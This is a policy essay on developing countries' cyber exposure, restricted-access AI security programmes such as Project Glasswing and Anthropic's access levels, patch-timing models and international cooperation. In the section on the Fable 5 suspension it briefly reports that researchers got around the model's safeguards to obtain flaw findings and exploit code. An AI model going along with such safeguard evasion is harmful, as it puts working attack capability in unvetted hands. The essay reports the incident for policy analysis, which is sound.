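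The count of 74 countries comes from a website where users report problems, so it may miss places where few people know the site. Estimates of the cost have a similar bias because they cover only insured losses, which leaves out clinics and small exporters without insurance. *Microsoft restores service to Outlook and Teams after global outage* (2026) quotes an analyst who expected insured losses of $300 million to $500 million, compared with $400 million to $1.5 billion for the CrowdStrike outage.

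Dependence on a foreign supplier also limits what a government can do. NPCI could disconnect C-Edge and require an audit before reconnecting it. If Malawi's finance ministry loses its email, it has no comparable power over Microsoft and its engineers cannot repair Microsoft's servers, so it can only wait or use something else.

### Whether large providers are safer

Large providers often defend themselves better than a small bank or ministry could. They have specialists on duty around the clock, install patches quickly and keep copies of data in several places. Indonesia's immigration service recovered quickly from the Surabaya attack because it moved to a commercial cloud. Large companies also tend to get new protection first. Microsoft, Google and Amazon were among those that received early access to Mythos Preview, according to FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* (2026), written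 for people who provide financial services to the poor.

Microsoft's email software shows the risks of both cloud hosting and running one's own servers. During the November 2026 outage, organisations that ran the software on their own servers were somewhat better off than cloud customers. But in early 2021, hackers used newly discovered flaws to break into tens of thousands of organisations that ran their own Exchange servers, while the cloud version was unaffected.

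CGAP's *Innovation for Inclusion*, a policy paper on financial services for poor people, says that renting computing power can greatly reduce upfront costs for institutions in low- and middle-income countries. It also warns that concentration among a few technology and cloud companies increases the risk to the whole financial system.

Suppose 100 small banks each run their own systems, and each has a 10 percent chance of a serious outage in any year. They then all move to one provider with a 1 percent chance.

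| | Separate systems | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| A given bank's chance of an outage in a year | 10% | 1% |
| Average number of bank outages in a year | 10 | 1 |
| Chance that all 100 fail together | Almost zero | 1% |

Each bank is ten times safer after the move, but the country now faces a 1 percent chance each year of losing all 100 at once. The move reduces average harm unless a bank's outage does more than ten times as much damage when all the others are down too. That could happen if customers normally get through an outage by using another bank.

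The calculation assumes that separate banks fail independently, but AI makes that less likely. If 100 banks run the same outdated program, an attacker with AI agents can try the same flaw on all of them in one night. Running separate copies of the program would then do little to protect them. FinDev Gateway is concerned about such attacks on many small institutions at once. A shared provider that patches quickly would protect the banks better, although it would also be a more valuable target.

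A well-run shared provider is probably the safer choice for most small banks and ministries. The remaining danger is a rare, large failure. A country can limit the harm by keeping a second payment route with a different operator, storing copies of essential records elsewhere, and being able to disconnect a supplier, as the National Payments Corporation of India did.

### When an outage would be catastrophic

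The Indian, Kenyan and Microsoft outages were costly or inconvenient, but none came close to a national catastrophe. An outage becomes catastrophic when many people cannot get food, water or medical care before service returns or someone arranges another way to supply them.

The harm from a payment outage depends on whether it outlasts people's stocks and credit. Suppose a family has food for three days, its local shop will give a week's credit, and the shop has ten days of stock but must pay its wholesaler on delivery. A two-day outage would be a nuisance, but after two weeks the shelves may be empty because the shop cannot pay for deliveries, even though the wholesaler's warehouse is full. Savings offer limited protection if they are in the account that has stopped working, and CGAP reports that nearly half of adults in low- and middle-income countries could not cover a month's expenses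 in an emergency.

A clinic that demands payment in advance may turn away a woman in labour within an hour of a payment outage, and she could die. One such death would not make the outage a national catastrophe, but many deaths become likely if the disruption lasts for weeks and pharmacies cannot restock insulin or hospitals cannot pay for oxygen.

If payments fail but other services keep working, a government has time to prevent much of the harm. It can guarantee wholesalers' bills, distribute cash or order clinics to treat patients first and charge them later. These measures need working phones, fuel and roads, so losing several services at once is much more dangerous. Without electricity, phone masts stop once their batteries and generator fuel run out, and mobile money stops with them. Water pumps and vaccine refrigerators may also fail.

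Hurricane Maria caused a combined failure of this kind in September 2017, when it cut off electricity and most mobile phone service across Puerto Rico. Some homes had no power for most of a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths over roughly the next five months. A cyberattack on the same services would probably kill fewer people, because the storm also destroyed homes and blocked roads, and engineers can often restart an undamaged power station within days.

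If two independent services each fail by accident on one random day a year, there is a 1 in 365 chance that they fail on the same day. But an attacker can target both on the same day, and AI reduces the number of people needed to break into several organisations at once. No known attacker has used AI to shut down a country's payments, power and phones together, and keeping them down for weeks would be much harder than breaking in. A cyberattack on a single payment or cloud company is therefore far more likely to be expensive than catastrophic, even in a country that depends heavily on it.

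## Who gets defensive AI tools, and when

A model that finds software flaws can help both defenders and attackers. A restricted-access programme gives such a model to vetted organisations, usually for defence, before the public can use it. Those organisations can then fix flaws while attackers still have weaker tools. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy brief from an American think tank, calls this differential access.

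The head start is temporary. When Anthropic launched the best-known programme, Project Glasswing, in April 2026, it warned that similar capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent software developer Willison (2026) accepted the case for holding the model back.

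A developing country benefits from the head start if someone checks the software it uses and its organisations install the fixes in time. Much of that software can be checked even if the country does not belong to any programme, because it comes from companies that belong to one.

### Project Glasswing

Glasswing began on 7 April with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that completed a simulated attack on a company network in British government tests. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, for a total of about 50. At first, the programme covered only organisations in the United States and Britain, according to NDTV Profit's *India Gets Access To Mythos AI Model As Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing*.

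Within two months the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Software companies released more fixes as a result. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had over five times as many patches as usual.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. Some ran power, water, health care or communications services, and many maintained software that other organisations depend on. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

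Choosing partners by reach protects the most people per place in the programme, but few systems in a small country reach 100 million people. Even M-Pesa has fewer than half that many monthly customers, and Rwanda has only about 15 million people. Anthropic did not present 100 million as a minimum, so smaller systems could qualify. But choosing by reach mainly protects the software Rwandans share with the rest of the world, and does much less for a tax system that only Rwanda uses.

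In August Anthropic put a newer model, Mythos 5, into Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests fixes. It also launched a $35 million fund to secure open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

A larger change came on 6 October, when Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a single programme with three levels of access to replace Glasswing and a separate scheme for security professionals. The details below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

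| Level | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams in companies, non-profits, universities and governments; infrastructure operators; some individual researchers | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, finding and confirming flaws |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test |
| Specialized | A limited group of organisations | Testing high-risk systems, such as power grids, telecom networks and government administrative networks |

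In principle, a ministry in Malawi can now apply for Defense access instead of waiting for an invitation, and Anthropic aims to respond within a few days. Specialized access remains much harder to get, because Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members received Specialized access without a new review for the models they already used.

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 of all these flaws are rated high or critical. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times larger, because the figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners.

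These figures count flaws found, and a flaw stays dangerous until users install the fix. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It began offering free scans to open-source projects and started a programme that provides models and on-site engineers to the people who defend power grids, water systems and transport networks.

### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

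On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with filters that blocked most cybersecurity work. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both versions. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

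The order was an export control, according to press reports. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended both versions for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. Anthropic later said officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and said they could find the same flaws. It trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests.

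That is mostly Anthropic's account, and the company had an interest in getting its product back on sale. The administration's public explanation was less specific. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards.

American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. In a letter of 26 June, the Commerce Secretary allowed Anthropic to release it to "certain trusted partners", which were more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The partners' foreign employees could use it too, according to The State of AI.

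On 30 June the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for both versions, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The next day, Fable 5 returned for users worldwide and Anthropic announced that it had restored Mythos 5. But Anthropic had just said it was still working with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad, so it is unclear when each foreign partner got the model back.

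The order targeted foreigners, but everyone lost and regained access to Fable 5 at the same time. Foreign organisations waited longer than others only for Mythos 5. Losing Mythos 5 was also more serious for a foreign hospital or power company, because Fable 5 would have blocked most security work anyway.

### OpenAI's restricted releases

OpenAI started a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Security professionals verify their identity, or an employer applies for a whole team, and OpenAI's models then refuse fewer of their requests. In April OpenAI said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also began offering some vetted members GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for defensive security work.

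OpenAI argued that it should not decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. A verification scheme suits a small foreign security team better than an invitation-only list because the team can apply. But the team may still struggle to prove its identity or pay for the model.

Within a month, the US government had also influenced who could use OpenAI's newest model. In late June, after a request from the Trump administration, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had approved. Wingrove and Metz report that OpenAI planned to release it more widely in the following weeks.

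### What India asked for and received

Anthropic did not name the 15 or more countries when it announced Glasswing's expansion. India appears to be the only developing country whose participation is well documented. Its experience is probably better than that of most developing countries, since it has a large software industry and is a market Anthropic wants.

India had no known member in the first group. In April its finance minister said the IT ministry was talking to the US administration and Anthropic, according to Elets CIO's *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026). India also wanted Anthropic to host its models inside the country. Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* reports that officials did not want banking, telecoms and critical infrastructure to use AI running on foreign systems.

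Indian organisations made do with other models in the meantime. According to ThePrint, the government's computer emergency team, CERT-In, was testing the Aadhaar national identity system in May. The large technology companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to repair their own software.

Several Indian organisations in cybersecurity, telecoms, banking and finance joined Glasswing in June. MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026) reports that fewer than ten joined and that the country's major IT services companies were not among them. The government had requested access for CERT-In.

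Sources disagree about when CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, got access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The Indian Express' *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 7 June that CERT-In and three other government agencies were "understood to have received access". Business Standard's *Govt's cybersecurity efforts get Anthropic's Claude Mythos boost* also described government agencies as having the model. But Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported that S. Krishnan, the head of the IT ministry, said on 3 July that India was still in talks with the Americans about joining Glasswing.

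Ten days later he called US export restrictions a hurdle, even though the controls on Mythos 5 had ended on 30 June. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) quotes him saying access was "still under negotiation". Perhaps Anthropic had promised access and the suspension delayed it, or perhaps the unnamed officials in the June reports spoke too soon.

Krishnan's estimate of what India could do without Mythos also varied. On 3 July he said existing models could do 60 to 70 percent of the testing, but in the later report the same percentage described how much of Mythos's capability the substitutes had. Neither report cites a test, so the figure is best read as an official's impression that India could do much of the work with other models.

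By early November, about seven months after Glasswing began, CERT-In had the access to Mythos that India had asked for, but was using the model only for small experiments. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* explains that the agency did not want to expose large amounts of sensitive government data to a model on somebody else's servers. Hosting the model in India would have addressed part of this concern.

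Rich countries outside the United States don't necessarily get priority access to new models either. Singapore signed an agreement with Anthropic in October that covers testing and evaluation. The agreement gives Singapore no such access, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*.

### How long an organisation stays exposed

A simple formula shows how early access and slow patching combine. Count the months from the launch of a restricted-access programme. A fix exists in month F, an organisation takes P months to install it, and attackers get an equally capable model in month L. The organisation is then exposed for this many months:

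exposure = max(0, F + P − L)

The numbers in the table are illustrative, with L set at 5.

| Organisation | F | P | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ministry using common software | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| Ministry whose own software nobody scanned | 5 | 12 | 12 |

The bank finishes in month 2, three months before attackers catch up. The first ministry uses the same software as the bank, so it gets the fix in the same month, but takes a year to install it. The second ministry wrote its own software and has no early access. It can find and fix its flaws only in month 5, when attackers can find them too.

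Early access would let the second ministry start fixing its flaws in month 1, cutting its exposure from 12 months to 8. Learning to install fixes in 3 months would instead cut its exposure to 3 months. With both improvements, it would have no exposure. In this example, faster patching reduces exposure by more than twice as much as early access, but a ministry that already patched quickly would gain little from patching faster.

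The formula underestimates exposure for common software, because once a fix is published, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what the flaw was. Suppose this takes them half a month. Attacks on the first ministry could then start in month 1.5 instead of month 5, and the ministry would be exposed for 11.5 months instead of 8. Even the bank would be exposed for half a month.

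This problem existed before advanced AI. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries through a flaw in Windows, although Microsoft had released a fix for supported versions two months earlier.

### How soon attackers catch up

The best public guide to L is AISI's July 2026 estimate that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would be due between August and November 2026. The first ministry in the example would be exposed for nine months if L were 4 and six months if L were 7.

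AISI based the estimate on closed models older than Mythos Preview, so catching up with Mythos Preview could take longer if it was an unusually large advance. But an attacker may not need a model that does as well on AISI's tests. A weaker model is enough to steal a ministry's payroll if it finds one flaw in the old payroll system.

Anthropic forecast in June that many other AI companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards. That would put L between 8 and 14 months after Glasswing's launch. If L is month 14, the ministry using common software would finish patching a month before it. The forecast is only Anthropic's opinion, and it covers closed models as well as open-weight ones, so it isn't a direct check on AISI's estimate.

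L also depends on the attacker. A large state's intelligence agency may find the same flaws with its own experts long before any open-weight model can, while a small criminal group may have to wait for someone to build an easy-to-use tool around the model.

A longer head start would not shorten the exposure of a ministry that gets its tools only when attackers do. If attackers' access (L) moved from month 5 to month 10, the ministry's access (F) would also move to month 10, and it would still be exposed for the 12 months it needs for installation. Slowing the spread of dangerous models helps organisations that can use the extra time, but it only postpones the risk for a country whose own software nobody is checking.

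### Whether wider access would protect more countries

Developing countries gain a great deal from a programme that leaves them out, because they use the same software as everyone else. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a clinic in Malawi can install the same update as a bank in New York. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine, according to jixiaxue 知识库 (2026), a Chinese site that hosts a translation of Anthropic's May update. The library's developers have fixed it. If device makers pass the fix on, it will probably protect more people than giving 50 more ministries access to Mythos Preview would have.

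This argument works best for software made by the programme's partners or by open-source projects that they scan. It doesn't cover default passwords, computers too old to receive updates, or widely used software from companies outside the programme. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) describes Finacle, a banking program made by Infosys, as widely used, but in May Infosys was testing its software without Mythos. Major Indian IT services companies were still outside the programme after the June expansion. India's software industry association argued that businesses worldwide depend on code from Indian companies, so by Anthropic's own standard of reach those companies had a good claim to a place.

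Wider access also raises the risk of a leak. If each organisation has a 0.1 percent chance per year of letting an attacker use its access, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is about 5 percent with 50 organisations, 18 percent with 200 and more than 99 percent with 5,000. The 0.1 percent is invented, and some organisations guard their accounts more carefully than others. But the risk has affected American policy. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, the US government objected that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecoms company.

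The harm from a leak depends on what leaks. Anthropic can close an account once it notices that criminals have stolen the login, but nobody can take back a stolen model. The makers of WannaCry relied on a similarly permanent leak, using an attack tool that someone had taken from the US National Security Agency and published. Giving a customer access to a model over the internet, however, doesn't give that customer a copy that could be stolen.

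Anthropic's Defense access is a compromise between no special access and Red Team access. Help Net Security reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten simulated cyber operations. Without special access, filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense access, filters stopped 46 and four succeeded. With Red Team access, filters stopped none and 34 succeeded. A stolen Defense account would therefore be much less useful for a complete attack than a stolen Red Team account, which makes it safer to give Defense access to many more organisations. However, Anthropic ran the test itself, and it didn't measure how often the same filters would interfere with defensive work.

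Access to defensive AI tools achieves little without people to act on the results. Anthropic says Mythos-class models find software flaws so easily that the bottleneck is now verifying, reporting and patching them. According to the translated May update, developers took an average of two weeks to write a fix for a high-severity flaw, and ministries would need more time to install it. Some open-source developers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

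A ministry with two programmers could be worse off with a list of 500 flaws it cannot repair, because an attacker who obtained the list could use it to break in. The models that find flaws can also write patches, which reduces the work, but someone still has to check that a patch doesn't stop pensions from being paid. Anthropic's offer of on-site engineers for critical infrastructure therefore suits this problem better than access to a model alone. Several small countries could also share a team that scans software and helps install fixes. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) makes a similar case for medium-sized powers, arguing that past cyber crises show they are stronger when they work together.

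The case for wider access is therefore strongest for organisations that maintain their own important software and have the staff to repair it, such as large Indian IT companies and some central banks and payment operators. A ministry that is a year behind on Windows updates would benefit more from a technician to install them than from access to Mythos.

### Companies deciding whom to protect

Critics object that a private company should not decide which countries get protection first. A government normally has some duty to protect its people and is accountable to them if it fails. Anthropic has no such duty to people in Kenya or Bolivia, and they cannot vote out its managers. It also makes money from its defensive products, so it has a reason to favour countries where it hopes to sell them. Critics could accept all its choices so far and still object, because a future choice may be worse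 and the people it harms could not appeal.

Anthropic's choices are also hard to examine. It did not name the organisations it added when it announced the June expansion. According to MyInd, Anthropic asked them not to discuss the details for a few days, and an Indian official expected the company to publish the names afterwards. Some secrecy has a security purpose, since a list of everyone with access to Mythos would show thieves whom to target. But Anthropic could publish how many organisations it accepts and rejects from each country without naming them.

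The US government's role adds to the objection. The June order showed that Washington could cut off foreign defenders without notice, and the government now helps review applicants for the least restricted access. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the suspension as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI. Semafor reports that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. Most developing countries have less influence there than these rich allies do.

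The United States also has an interest in foreign systems remaining vulnerable. According to The Indian Express, the Financial Times reported in June that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. An unnamed source quoted in the report mentioned China and Iran as possible targets. The report doesn't show that anyone refused a country access in order to spy on it, but a government worried about American espionage would have reason to distrust a selection process in which American officials take part.

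The main defence of the current arrangement is that somebody has to choose who gets access while the model is too dangerous to release to everyone. Anthropic built it, knows what it can do and was able to start within days. An international body would have needed time to agree on rules, and flaws in common software would have gone unfixed in the meantime. Foreign organisations also benefit from Anthropic's choices. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), which criticises Washington's volatile approach, notes that access to such models can help defenders around the world.

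That defence is convincing for the first weeks of an emergency. It weakens as the programme becomes a permanent system with application forms and membership levels, because there is then time to set public criteria and hear appeals. Anthropic wants government decisions about access to follow a transparent and durable process, and critics can reasonably ask the same of Anthropic. The October changes are an improvement because organisations can now apply under published rules. But Anthropic still makes the final decision, and only one government has a formal role in the least restricted access.

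## How exclusion changes countries' reasons to cooperate

A government with no say over who gets defensive AI tools can still protect other countries by reporting outbreaks promptly, arresting hackers who attack foreigners and making its DNA suppliers check their customers. If it refuses, the harm to other countries depends on how countries' efforts combine.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in which separate contributions produce a shared benefit. Anomaly (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Scott Barrett's book of the same name, illustrates them with climate change, polio and asteroids:

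- With a sum, the benefit depends on the total. Slowing climate change works this way, so Monaco's emissions hardly matter.
- With a weakest link, only the smallest contribution counts. The world can eradicate polio only if every country does.
- With a best shot, only the largest contribution counts. If one country can deflect an asteroid, the others need do nothing.

Suppose three countries contribute 1, 4 and 7 units of effort. The benefit is 12 under the sum rule, 1 under the weakest-link rule and 7 under the best-shot rule. If the country doing least raises its effort from 1 to 3, the benefit rises by a sixth to 14 under the sum rule, triples to 3 under the weakest-link rule and stays at 7 under the best-shot rule.

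The rule also affects how tempting it is to leave the work to others. A country that cuts its effort under the weakest-link rule may reduce its own benefit, whereas under the best-shot rule every country can wait for another to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this with volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. As they expected, people left the work to others least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

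Developing a vaccine or a software patch is a best-shot task, meaning that one good design can serve everyone. For example, the developers of wolfSSL fixed a flaw that affected billions of devices. Producing the vaccine is closer to a sum of everyone's efforts, because every factory adds doses. Installing a patch mainly protects whoever installs it.

Outbreak surveillance depends most on the country that makes the smallest effort, because a laboratory in Germany cannot test patients in Ituri until someone sends it their samples. But a country can partly make up for its neighbour's failure. Nigeria traced all the contacts of its only Ebola patient even though Congo had lost a month at the start. Economists call such tasks "weaker-link", and *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that well-designed institutions can increase cooperation on them.

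The benefits of policing attackers partly add up across countries, since each arrest removes someone who might attack again. But when criminals can move to whichever country is least likely to arrest them, policing becomes a weaker-link task, meaning that the countries with the weakest enforcement have the most effect on everyone's safety. Criminals also need decent internet connections and a way to turn ransoms into spendable money, so many of the poorest countries would make bad hideouts.

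Controlling the training of powerful models is a weakest-link task among the countries where someone can train one. The danger depends on the least careful of these countries, and a country without the chips or engineers makes little difference. Controlling release works the same way, since a single developer can publish a dangerous model's parameters. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* has a separate chapter on agreements of this kind, which he calls "mutual restraint".

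### When a poor country declines

People in a weakest-link experiment may cooperate because they all gain from it, but a poor country may not gain from cooperating. Suppose two countries must each pay 3 to build a disease surveillance system that works only if both take part. The system would be worth 10 to the rich country and 2 to the poor one. The table shows each country's gain after costs.

| | Poor country pays | Poor country does not pay |
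|---|---|---|
| Rich country pays | Rich 7, poor −1 | Rich −3, poor 0 |
| Rich country does not pay | Rich 0, poor −3 | Rich 0, poor 0 |

The poor country would lose 1 by paying, even if the rich country also paid, so it declines. The rich country then has no reason to pay either. Both get nothing, although cooperating would have given them a combined benefit of 12 for a total cost of 6.

A transfer solves the problem. If the rich country pays the poor one an amount T for taking part, the rich country ends up with 7 − T and the poor one with T − 1, so both are better off whenever T is between 1 and 7. The payment has to depend on the work, or the poor country could take the money and still not take part. Equipment or engineers could replace some of the cash. If they cut the poor country's own cost from 3 to 1, it would gain 1 from taking part even without a payment.

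Paying for wide participation can become expensive. The rich country could pay six poor countries like this one slightly more than 1 each and still benefit, but paying seven would take more than its gain of 7, so several rich countries would have to share the cost. Any of the seven could also hold out for a larger payment, because the system fails without that country.

Something similar happened with smallpox. Health officials worried about "ping-pong smallpox", in which countries keep reinfecting one another, and in 1960 a WHO conference urged all affected countries to vaccinate at the same time. According to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, Brazil and many African countries declined to start vaccinating. From 1967 WHO had money set aside for smallpox, and even small sums helped it persuade governments to expand their programmes. This suggests that many reluctant governments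 had thought the campaign a poor use of their own money but would take part once others shared the cost.

### Why an excluded country might not cooperate

Exclusion could reduce cooperation in at least five ways. Each needs a different remedy and would leave different evidence, although they look similar at first because in each case a government fails to do what others want.

A country may stay out because the rules burden it more than they benefit it. People who write rules without the countries concerned can easily overlook these burdens. For example, a requirement to buy DNA only from certified suppliers might add a few days to an order in Boston but leave a laboratory in Malawi with no supplier that delivers there. If such burdens are the obstacle, governments would probably object to particular provisions and join once someone funds compliance or the provisions become easier to meet.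 Including these governments in the rule-making would help only if they could change the terms.

Governments may also distrust others' claims about risk. Abungu and colleagues expect that countries which have to fight for a voice will respond with "deep suspicion" and support any rules only weakly, though they cite no case in which this has happened. There are grounds for suspicion, because many warnings about AI-assisted attacks come from companies that sell defences, and the US government gave no details of the danger when it cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

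In the surveillance example, distrust increases the transfer a poor country would need to cooperate. If the country thought there was only a 50 percent chance that the danger was real, it would value the system at 1 instead of 2, so it would want a transfer of more than 2 instead of more than 1. If it thought the danger was invented, it would want its full cost of 3 back. Distrustful governments would therefore probably reject even cheap measures unless someone else paid for them, but change their minds when their own scientists confirmed the danger. Repeated warnings from foreign experts would probably have little effect.

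A government that lacks information may still be willing to help, but it cannot warn its hospitals about a flaw it hasn't been told about. If missing information is what stops governments from acting, then even those that resent being left out of decisions should act soon after they are told.

Low capacity should produce yet another pattern, in which a government signs the agreement, tries to comply and fails, then does better when it gets staff or equipment, even though the rules stay the same. Congo's badly handled Ebola samples fit this pattern. Exclusion is only part of the explanation in such cases, because access to training and equipment might help a country keep blood samples cold, but a seat on an international committee would not.

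Finally, a rival power may make a better offer. A country that cannot get an American model on acceptable terms may take a Chinese one, together with Chinese cloud services and technical standards. If the rival in the worked example offers the poor country 2 to stay out of the surveillance system, the rich country has to pay more than 3 instead of more than 1. If the rival offers 6, the rich country would not be willing to pay enough. If rival offers have this effect, countries courted by two powers would drop or renegotiate commitments soon after a new offer, while similar countries courted by only one would keep theirs.

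Rivalry can also increase cooperation if both rivals want credit for the same project. *Rethinking malaria* attributes part of the success of smallpox eradication to strong support from the United States and the Soviet Union, which both saw a chance to gain influence abroad.

India's long wait for Claude Mythos Preview is a partial test of how exclusion affects cooperation. India stayed in the negotiations despite being excluded, but it still hoped to get the model, which gave it a good reason to stay on friendly terms. A country with no such hope might behave differently.

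### Which developing countries have influence

These reactions matter more if the excluded country controls something others need. Abungu and colleagues identified four sources of such influence in 2023, but they were mainly concerned with AI systems that pursue harmful goals of their own, not with people who use AI to attack. Their argument partly applies to these attacks too, because both dangers involve the same data centres and models.

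**Data centres.** Training a powerful model takes many chips in a building with enough electricity and cooling. The building can be far from the model's users, because they do not have to wait for the results of training. Abungu and colleagues cited an estimate that only 325 to 1,400 data centres in the world were large enough for an AI supercomputer, which then needed about 10 megawatts or more. They expected cheap land and tax breaks to attract more large data centres to countries such as India, where Amazon and Microsoft each planned over a gigawatt of capacity within ten years. The host government could require companies to report large training runs, send inspectors and fine companies that hid something.

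Investment in India has continued. In October 2025, for example, Google announced a $15 billion data-centre project in Visakhapatnam. But 10 megawatts is now far too small for the largest training runs, so fewer sites matter. Abungu and colleagues also assumed that India was unlikely to lose access to the best chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries, including India. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on advanced chips, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026). A country that hosts a data centre can inspect it or cut off its power, but the US government can stop the chips from arriving. Abungu and colleagues thought American regulation was probably the main way to control American companies' training runs abroad.

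Developers can improve a model with human feedback, by having people choose the better of several answers. They train a second model to predict those choices, then use its predictions to train the first. Companies often hired people in poorer countries for related labelling work. Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, reportedly paid workers in Kenya about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggested that governments could slow the development of dangerous systems by raising minimum wages or taxes, which would make such work more expensive. They conceded that rich companies might pay the higher prices.

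This source of influence looks weaker in 2026. Developers now do much of their training on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and they also use AI models to judge other models' answers. Abungu and colleagues had foreseen that such methods might undermine their point. Companies can also move labelling work out of Kenya more easily than they can move a data centre, so Kenya would need competing countries to raise their prices too. Human feedback is also partly a safety method, so making it more expensive might lead a company to use less of it and release a less safe model.

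Adapting an open model costs far less than training a new one. The paper's main example was Vicuna, a chatbot whose developers trained an open model from Meta on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. They put its quality at 92 percent of ChatGPT's, but later research found that such copies mostly picked up the original's style rather than its knowledge. Better training data gave better results. India had plenty of people able to do this work. According to a 2022 report, its developers contributed 24.2 percent of the AI projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, compared with 14 percent from the United States.

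This part of the argument is stronger now that the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. But the Indian government has little control over these models. Its rules would bind a company in Bangalore but wouldn't stop a hacker in Taiwan from downloading the same model. Developers decide whether to publish their models, and several leading open-weight developers, including DeepSeek, are in China.

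Abungu and colleagues use "narrative" to mean a shared story about what a policy is for. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, India argued that rich countries had caused most of the problem and should therefore make the largest cuts. India was the world's third-largest emitter and presented itself as a leader of developing countries. The final agreement says developed countries should lead with absolute cuts across their whole economies, but only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets.

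Their other analogy is the dispute over drug patents. A 1994 trade agreement required countries to protect patents for at least 20 years. When HIV/AIDS was killing many people in South Africa and elsewhere, African governments argued that public health should come before patents. In 2001, trade ministers in Doha confirmed that a government could license other companies to make a patented drug without the owner's consent. A 2003 decision let countries without suitable factories import drugs made under such licenses.

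The Doha and Paris analogies are evidence that developing countries can change international rules, but there they won lighter obligations or more freedom for themselves, which is easier than making a powerful country restrain itself. India also had leverage in Paris because no climate agreement could do much without one of the largest emitters. Most developing countries have no comparable leverage over AI training. The closest parallel to Doha would be a campaign for access to defensive models, because the excluded countries would be seeking permission to use something that already exists.

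Developing countries' influence on AI governance since 2023 has been mixed. According to Chesterman, India emphasised AI's impact and a fair distribution of its benefits when it hosted the international summit that had begun as a meeting on AI safety. So a developing country can change what leaders discuss. But Chesterman also observes that states more able to deploy autonomous weapons have tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments on them. Majority support for restraint has not been enough to restrain the states that have these weapons.

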